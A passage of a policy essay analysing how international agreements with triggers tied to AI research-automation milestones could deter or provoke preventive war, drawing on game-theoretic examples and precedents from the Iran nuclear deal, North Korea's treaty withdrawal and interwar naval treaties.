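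Agreements could instead use several smaller milestones, each with a modest duty. No single date would then look like the last chance to act, and each side would see the other keep some promises before the more demanding ones took effect. If the leader met three small requirements, the rival might reasonably raise its estimate of q. This evidence is weak, though, because the gain from cheating is largest at the end, so a leader planning to cheat then would have good reason to meet the first three. Small steps also make it hard to respond to a breach, because no single breach seems worth a crisis.

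### The leader's reasons to sprint or stop short

A milestone also changes the leader's incentives. If the duties freeze each side where it stands when the trigger fires, the leader wants to be as powerful as possible at that point. In the example, each additional 0.1 in its chance of winning is worth 1.6 to it, so it may speed up its research in the last months before the milestone, when the rival is most nervous. A cap set at an absolute level removes that incentive, because the leader would have to give back whatever it gained by sprinting. But a cap would have to apply to something countable, such as chips, and the leader could keep its gains in anything the agreement did not count.

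The leader could also stop just short of the trigger. If the trigger is AI doing half of the research, a government might hold its laboratories at 49% while it built the data centres it would need to go further. It would break no rule, but it could cross the line and pull ahead within months. If the leader has only one chance to jump ahead, the rival attacks only if the jump is more than 57% likely. But if the rival faces the same risk every year that the leader will break out unseen, a risk of about 14% a year is enough for it to attack, because it expects the jump sooner or later.

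The leader could also advance in steps too small to object to, the tactic that worried MIRI. IAPS suggests that a rival can show its limits by starting with small responses and leaving time for talks. This works against gradual advances, but less well against a leader waiting next to the line, because the rival may then have time for only one response.

Inspections that begin well before the line would address this better, because they would tell the rival how close the leader was and how quickly it could cross. They also reduce the trust that the rival needs. If inspectors had an even chance of catching a breach before the odds moved, the required q would fall from 54% to about 37%, and at four chances in five it would fall to 19%. (A leader could also cross the line and conceal it, which would leave the rival to its own intelligence services, as in Debs and Monteiro's game.)

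Inspection exposes secrets, and Gan cites an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that this danger is why arms control is rare. Inspectors would also learn where the computers are, which a distrustful rival could use to plan an attack. Gan's limit of 18.9 months leaves out this risk because the model includes only the money spent on monitoring. IAPS warns of the opposite danger, that without confidence in the other side's compliance, each state faces pressure to defect first.

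An agreement that binds both sides would be easier for the leader to accept. In Gan's calibration, the follower draws 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it would catch up in 12 months if the leader stopped alone. A leader bound alone would therefore lose its lead, and the rival would have good reason to doubt that it would comply. If the trigger stops both, the leader keeps its lead and the rival avoids the leader's jump ahead. In Gan's example, verified safety research on both sides extends the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperating more valuable and breaking out less tempting.

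Mutual duties work best between a leader and a somewhat distant rival, because a close competitor has more to gain from cheating and there is less time to catch it. Gan finds that a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Sabotage is also most attractive to a close competitor.

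### False alarms and disputed readings

A trigger can fire when no jump is coming. Suppose that the rival puts r at 30%, and that the trigger always fires before a real jump but also fires in 20% of the cases where there is none. When it fires, the chance that the jump is real is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or about 68%. A rival with no trust in the leader attacks whenever the trigger fires, so the total chance of an attack is 44%. That includes 14 percentage points in which the leader is building nothing dangerous.

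More careful testing reduces such mistakes. If the agreement required two independent tests, each with the same 20% error, the chance of an attack on a leader with no jump ahead would fall from 14% to under 3%. But two positive tests would also make the rival much surer that the leader had jumped ahead. To hold back, the rival needs to put q at about 21% after one positive test and 47% after two. Some rivals would wait if a noisy trigger left them in doubt, so improving the tests without improving trust would shift the danger from leaders who haven't jumped ahead to those who have.

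Confirmation also takes time. In the earlier example, a rival's threat of war still deterred the leader for a little under four months after a breach, and a second test lasting two months would use up just over half of that time. The leader could agree to stop while the tests were running, which would solve the problem if it did so.

Disputes over what a measurement shows may be harder to settle than errors in the measurement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that existing thresholds for AI are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 27 nations and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, and 16 developers signed safety commitments. Companies have since published frameworks whose thresholds are meant to trigger measures such as pausing deployment. A company can decide for itself what a phrase like "significantly accelerates research"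 means, but two hostile governments would each interpret it in their own favour, and the state that was ahead would have the data.

Sharper definitions create a different problem, which the interviewed researchers called a specification problem. The more exactly a threshold is defined, for example as a score on a named test, the less closely it matches the danger it was chosen to represent. A laboratory could train its models to fall just below the score, or pass the test with a system that was useless for real research. One former researcher at a leading laboratory still preferred crude thresholds, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". They may be the right choice for a rival deciding whether to go to war, because a simple count that both sides accept gives neither government grounds to claim that the other has lied, even though it will sometimes mismeasure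 the danger.

### A trigger as grounds for war

Governments that want a preventive war usually want someone else to appear to have caused it. Some historians hold that German leaders in 1914 preferred war soon to war later, yet insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. In 1964 President Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites. An agreement with a trigger could supply the provocation. Both governments would have agreed in writing that a particular milestone was dangerous, and a rival that wanted war could tell its public, its allies and its own doubters that the milestone had been reached.

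A trigger can invite an attack by giving the rival a public justification, which removes the blame that would otherwise hold it back. Suppose the rival would lose 1 unit in trade and friends if it attacked unprovoked. It would then wait as long as it put q at 38% or more. If the trigger removed that loss, the rival would again wait only if it put q at 54% or more. A rival whose trust in the leader lay between those figures would attack only if it had the public justification.

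An IAPS essay roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will come to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect that, the essay gives a 60% chance that it will act, by anything from cyberattacks to strikes, in ways that delay American AI by six months or more. The combined chance is 42%. If a trigger fired and convinced China that it faced such a loss, the chance of such action would rise to about 60%. These are one analyst's estimates, and a milestone in automation would not fully settle what China expected. Still, they suggest that what people take a trigger's firing to mean could matter about as much as the technical fact behind it.

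To discourage an attack, the agreement could state that reaching the milestone is not a breach, and that it obliges both sides to pause and admit inspectors. A state that attacked at that point would be violating the agreement. The rival would have a case for force only if the leader visibly refused to pause. Such a refusal would also give third states a clear moment to impose sanctions, and a leader that expected sanctions would have one more reason to comply.

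A trigger's wording won't prevent an attack if the rival chooses to allege a breach. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in its last strategic arms treaty with the United States, alleging American non-compliance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* treats this episode as part of the closest precedent for an AI agreement. A government that had decided to attack could claim that inspectors had been denied access or that a hidden laboratory was still operating. The claim would be harder to answer for AI than for missiles, because the leader could disprove it only by opening its research to the state threatening it.

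## What thresholds did in past arms agreements

No government has yet signed an agreement whose duties begin at a milestone in AI research, so evidence on how such thresholds work has to come from agreements on other weapons. The nuclear deals with Iran and North Korea and the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s all contained a measured limit, or a clause agreed in advance, that freed states to act when someone crossed the limit or invoked the clause. Iran, North Korea and Japan count as the leaders here because others expected their power to rise, although each was weaker than the countries trying to restrain it. The outcome in each case depended on how much time remained when a state reached the threshold, whether others could see it do so, what they could still do about it, and who acted first.

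### Iran's year of warning

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. That share is under 5% in ordinary reactor fuel and about 90% in a bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the limits meant that Iran would need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in its declared plants. Negotiators called this interval the breakout time. The limits applied to things inspectors could measure, such as the number of centrifuges and the weight of uranium, rather than to Iran's intentions.

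The line was set early because a year left time to notice a breach, argue about it and respond. But the estimate covered only declared plants, while the American government thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. The limits would also begin to expire in January 2026, after which the one-year margin would shrink even if everyone kept the deal. This resembles the pause in the running example that only postpones the jump. President Trump cited the expiry dates as one reason for leaving the agreement in May 2018.

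Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits when the United States left the nuclear deal. A new American government dropped its predecessor's promise, which is closer to what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem than to the theory's prediction that the leading state will break its promise once it is stronger.

Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. From July 2019 it exceeded them step by step, and in February 2021 it ended the extra monitoring that the deal required. By March 2022 an American official put the breakout time at as little as one week. A return to the old limits would no longer have restored the full one-year breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. By American estimates, Iran would still have needed several months to a year to turn the uranium into a weapon.

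After the measured warning time fell from a year to a week, more than three years passed before anyone bombed Iran's nuclear sites, though Israel was widely believed to be behind sabotage and assassinations in the meantime. The alarmingly short warning time did not by itself lead to an open attack.

### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. On 12 June 2025 its board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, the first such finding in almost two decades (Jones, 2025, *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*). Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and American aircraft joined on 22 June.

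The order of events suggests that the finding set off the attack. Iranian officials say the finding gave Israel "political cover", according to Newsmax's *Iran Backs Out of Deal Allowing Nuclear Inspections* (2025), citing the New York Times. This is the danger described earlier, that a trigger gives a justification to a state that already wants to strike.

There is stronger evidence that Israel decided to attack before the board's vote. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had first planned the attack for April 2025. Fighting in 2024 had damaged Iran's air defences and weakened its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, which made an attack less dangerous for Israel. Trump had also set a sixty-day limit for talks with Iran, which began on 12 April according to The Iran Primer, and on the day of the attack he remarked that it was day 61. If a threshold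 did affect the timing, it is at least as plausible that it was this deadline as that it was the board's vote.

The finding also gave little indication of how close Iran was to a bomb. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) based it on uranium particles at undeclared places that Iran had not credibly explained, missing information about nuclear material and equipment, and Iran's refusal to apply a reporting rule. Inspectors had been asking about the particles since 2018. American intelligence agencies said in 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, later said that in June 2025 his agency had no information of a systematic programme to build one. The strikes targeted a capability Iran might soon have, which makes them preventive in the sense used here.

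The finding probably affected how others judged the attack, and perhaps its exact day, but not the decision to attack. Iran responded to the finding the same day by announcing that it had ordered a new enrichment plant, Iran International reported.

The formal consequence of a breach is a report to the United Nations Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) recounts that the board postponed this step three times before voting for it on 9 September 2026. The bombing came fifteen months before that vote. An agreement that leaves a long gap between a finding and its consequence gives impatient states time to act on their own.

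### A penalty with an expiry date

The 2015 deal also had a penalty clause, known as snapback. Any participant could notify the Security Council that it considered Iran to be in serious breach. The old sanctions then returned unless the council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue sanctions relief. Russia and China could normally veto United Nations sanctions on Iran, but vetoing this resolution would bring the sanctions back.

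The United States first tried to use the clause in August 2020, but failed after the other participants argued that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany invoked the clause on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The clause would have lapsed on 18 October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Russia, China and Iran still argue that the three European governments had no right to use it because those governments had stopped keeping their own commitments.

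The expiry date clearly affected the timing. FDD's *FAQ* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours sanctions, had argued in July that time was running out. Because the process took 30 days, the three governments could not wait much beyond the middle of September. The clause had given them something to bargain with, and they had offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in and resumed talks, but the bargain failed. This is a reason not to put an end date on the power to impose a penalty in an AI agreement, since the approaching date can become a reason to impose it.

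It is unclear how much the clause deterred Iran before 2025. American sanctions had already cut off much of its trade after 2018, which left less for the United Nations measures to cut. Those measures did not bring back the limits or the inspections either. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA reached a preliminary understanding on resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled it in November after the agency's board passed another resolution. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport 2025) describes the cancellation as a response to that vote. Iran may have wanted an excuse, but formal pressure coincided with a loss of access for inspectors more than once.

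### War and blindness in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, negotiations were still under way and the stated aim was to destroy Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities. Inspectors had provided no new measurement before this attack, because they had not seen the bombed sites for eight months. American intelligence assessed that Iran had been intending to recover from the earlier damage. Grossi told the Security Council in October that his agency had seen no repair or rebuilding at those sites since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Both statements can be true, since satellite images may not show an intention to rebuild.

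The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues that Trump was impatient partly because his envoys misunderstood Iran's programme and its offers. If so, better measurement would have helped only with someone at the talks who could interpret the results.

In June 2026 Iran reaffirmed in a memorandum with the United States that it would not build nuclear weapons, but inspectors still could not verify this. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that by November they had visited only the Bushehr power plant since the strikes, and that the IAEA could no longer conclude that Iran had kept its nuclear material out of weapons. The missing material includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran had declared a new enrichment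 plant at Isfahan just before the 2025 strikes. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began, and Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that they still do not know its exact location.

Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors would have no access until the war was definitively over. He suspected that the request for inspections was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Inspectors probably have no such purpose, but the suspicion is reasonable for a government under threat of another attack. An attack can thus end the inspections needed to measure what survived it. On 23 November the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said that parliament was ready to pass a law withdrawing Iran from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without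 nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them (TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). North Korea has already left the treaty.

### North Korea and the ninety-day clause

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its highest interests. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium and asked to see two more sites. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

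The crisis returned in the spring of 1994, when North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The Clinton administration prepared options that included bombing the site. American commanders estimated that a war would cause about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months, and North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June and obtained an offer to freeze the programme, which became the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under inspection, and in return it was to receive half a million tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two reactors less suited to making bombs.

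Under this deal, North Korea had to satisfy the inspectors fully only when a significant part of the reactor project was complete, before the key nuclear parts arrived. This let both sides sign without settling the hardest question. But construction ran years late, with the first concrete poured only in August 2002, and the project never reached the point that required full inspection. That October, American officials confronted North Korea over a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second path to a bomb that the freeze on plutonium had not covered. Fuel deliveries stopped, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors.

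On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served 89 days of its three-month notice in 1993. Other governments thought it had to give a new three months' notice. The Security Council imposed no penalty during those three months. The United States was about to invade Iraq, South Korea opposed any attack, and the threat to Seoul was as great as in 1994. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

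The threshold at Yongbyon was visible and came fairly early, since North Korea still had to extract the plutonium from the fuel. The withdrawal notice came much later, when American intelligence thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. It was unclear who broke the deal first, because North Korea had pursued enrichment in secret while the United States and its partners had fallen far behind on the reactors. Peace held mainly because of the damage a war would do, and because the shift in power was too small to justify one. A few bombs would not let North Korea conquer the South while American forces remained there. The case therefore gives little reason to expect peace when a leading state stands to gain much more power, but it shows that a notice period gives no protection if nobody is willing to act during it.

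### Naval limits that rose when others broke them

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5 to 5 to 3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The London treaty of 1930 extended limits to smaller warships for the first three powers. Because France and Italy did not join that part, the treaty included a provision known as the escalator clause. If building by an outside power threatened a signatory's security, that signatory could announce an increase in its own fleet, and the others could then add ships in proportion. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

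Japan wanted parity, so in December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the 1922 Washington treaty required to withdraw, and in January 1936 it walked out of the talks on a successor. That March, Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. Under one escalator clause, the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any signatory of the Washington treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Under another, the parties could consult and exceed the limits if an outside power built ships beyond them.

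Japan refused the gun limit, so the escalator clause raised it, but the higher limit helped only states that had prepared to use it. The United States had designed its new *North Carolina* battleships so that it could swap the smaller guns for larger ones, and it did. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its own ships and kept them to avoid delay.

In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, behind screens at the Kure shipyard. Western governments did not know its true size. In February 1938 the three treaty powers asked Japan to confirm that it was not building beyond 35,000 tons. Japan declined, and they treated the refusal as sufficient grounds to invoke the second escalator clause. In June they raised their limit to 45,000 tons.

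Here a refusal to answer served as the trigger, so the other powers did not have to prove the breach. An AI agreement could copy that rule by letting the other governments' obligations lapse if one government refuses to answer inspectors' questions about its automated research.

The escalator let the remaining parties match Japan's building so that their restraint would not leave them weaker. It was not a punishment, since Japan had left lawfully. The remaining parties had time to respond because a battleship took about four years to build. *North Carolina* entered service in April 1941, eight months before *Yamato*. Matching works when states start close together and can build at similar speeds. If a leader's AI research had already sped up tenfold, releasing a rival from its limits would not let it catch up.

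No state attacked Japan for leaving the naval treaties. Japan struck first, in December 1941, when its navy expected to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's strength to about 30% by 1944. The American oil embargo was the more immediate cause, and the largest American building programme was a response to the fall of France in 1940, not to the escalator clause. Still, after abandoning the limits, Japan came to expect decline because the United States could outbuild it.

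### How AI research differs

| | Iran | North Korea | Naval treaties | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the line to new power | A year under the deal; for the uranium alone, under a week by 2025 | Nearly four years from withdrawal to a test | About four years to build a battleship | Unknown, possibly weeks |
| What others could see | Nearly all declared work until 2021, very little since June 2025 | The reactor, but not the enrichment | The shipyards, but not the size of the ships | Chips and buildings, but little of the research |
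| What others could do | Sanctions and air strikes | Sanctions, or a war that endangered Seoul | Build more ships | Embargo, sabotage, or war between nuclear powers |
| Who moved first | The United States left the deal | Disputed | Japan | No case yet |

The largest difference is speed. If AI research ran at ten times the old pace, as in the earlier illustration, a year of warning would shrink to about five weeks, and a procedure like snapback would use up 30 days of it. A state that gave ninety days' notice of withdrawal would make two and a half years of progress at the old pace before the notice ran out. Even the fastest of these agreements depended on diplomats having time to meet. For AI, the response would have to be ready in advance, as the American gun turrets were, and begin when the question arises, before everyone agrees on the answer.

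Inspection is also harder for AI. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that the effect of dual use on arms control depends on whether outsiders can tell a weapon from its civilian counterpart and how deeply the technology is woven into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Warships were easy to tell from merchant ships. Enrichment plants can make either fuel or bomb material, but they sit in a small, separate industry, so an inspector inside one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, and the technology is deeply woven into both the economy and the armed forces, so Vaynman and Volpe place it in the "dead zone" mentioned earlier. In their Perry World House chapter, they reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA for the same reasons.

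Vaynman and Volpe are persuasive about military uses of AI, but a trigger on research automation needs a narrower measurement. An inspector would have to determine only how much of the research AI was doing and how fast it was improving. This removes the difficulty of telling civilian models from military ones, but inspections could still expose a laboratory's records of its own research, which are among its most valuable secrets. Iran's case also suggests that they are too optimistic about nuclear inspections, which become sensitive once a government expects the information to guide the next strike.

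The chapter assumes that no major power will reach an important AI milestone long before the others, and that companies will make most breakthroughs public. If so, there is less need for a trigger. Self-acceleration could make that assumption fail, because a small lead might grow before others could copy the breakthrough behind it. War on the Rocks adds that some arms agreements rested partly on both sides accepting equal strength and shared vulnerability, and that a race that might produce a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis.

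Governments could still reduce some of the difficulty through their own choices. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American and Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles at first used similar launch sites. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos at remote sites, while space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. States could similarly separate automated research by confining it to declared data centres, where inspectors would know what to measure. Those sites would then be the obvious targets for a rival that chose preventive war.
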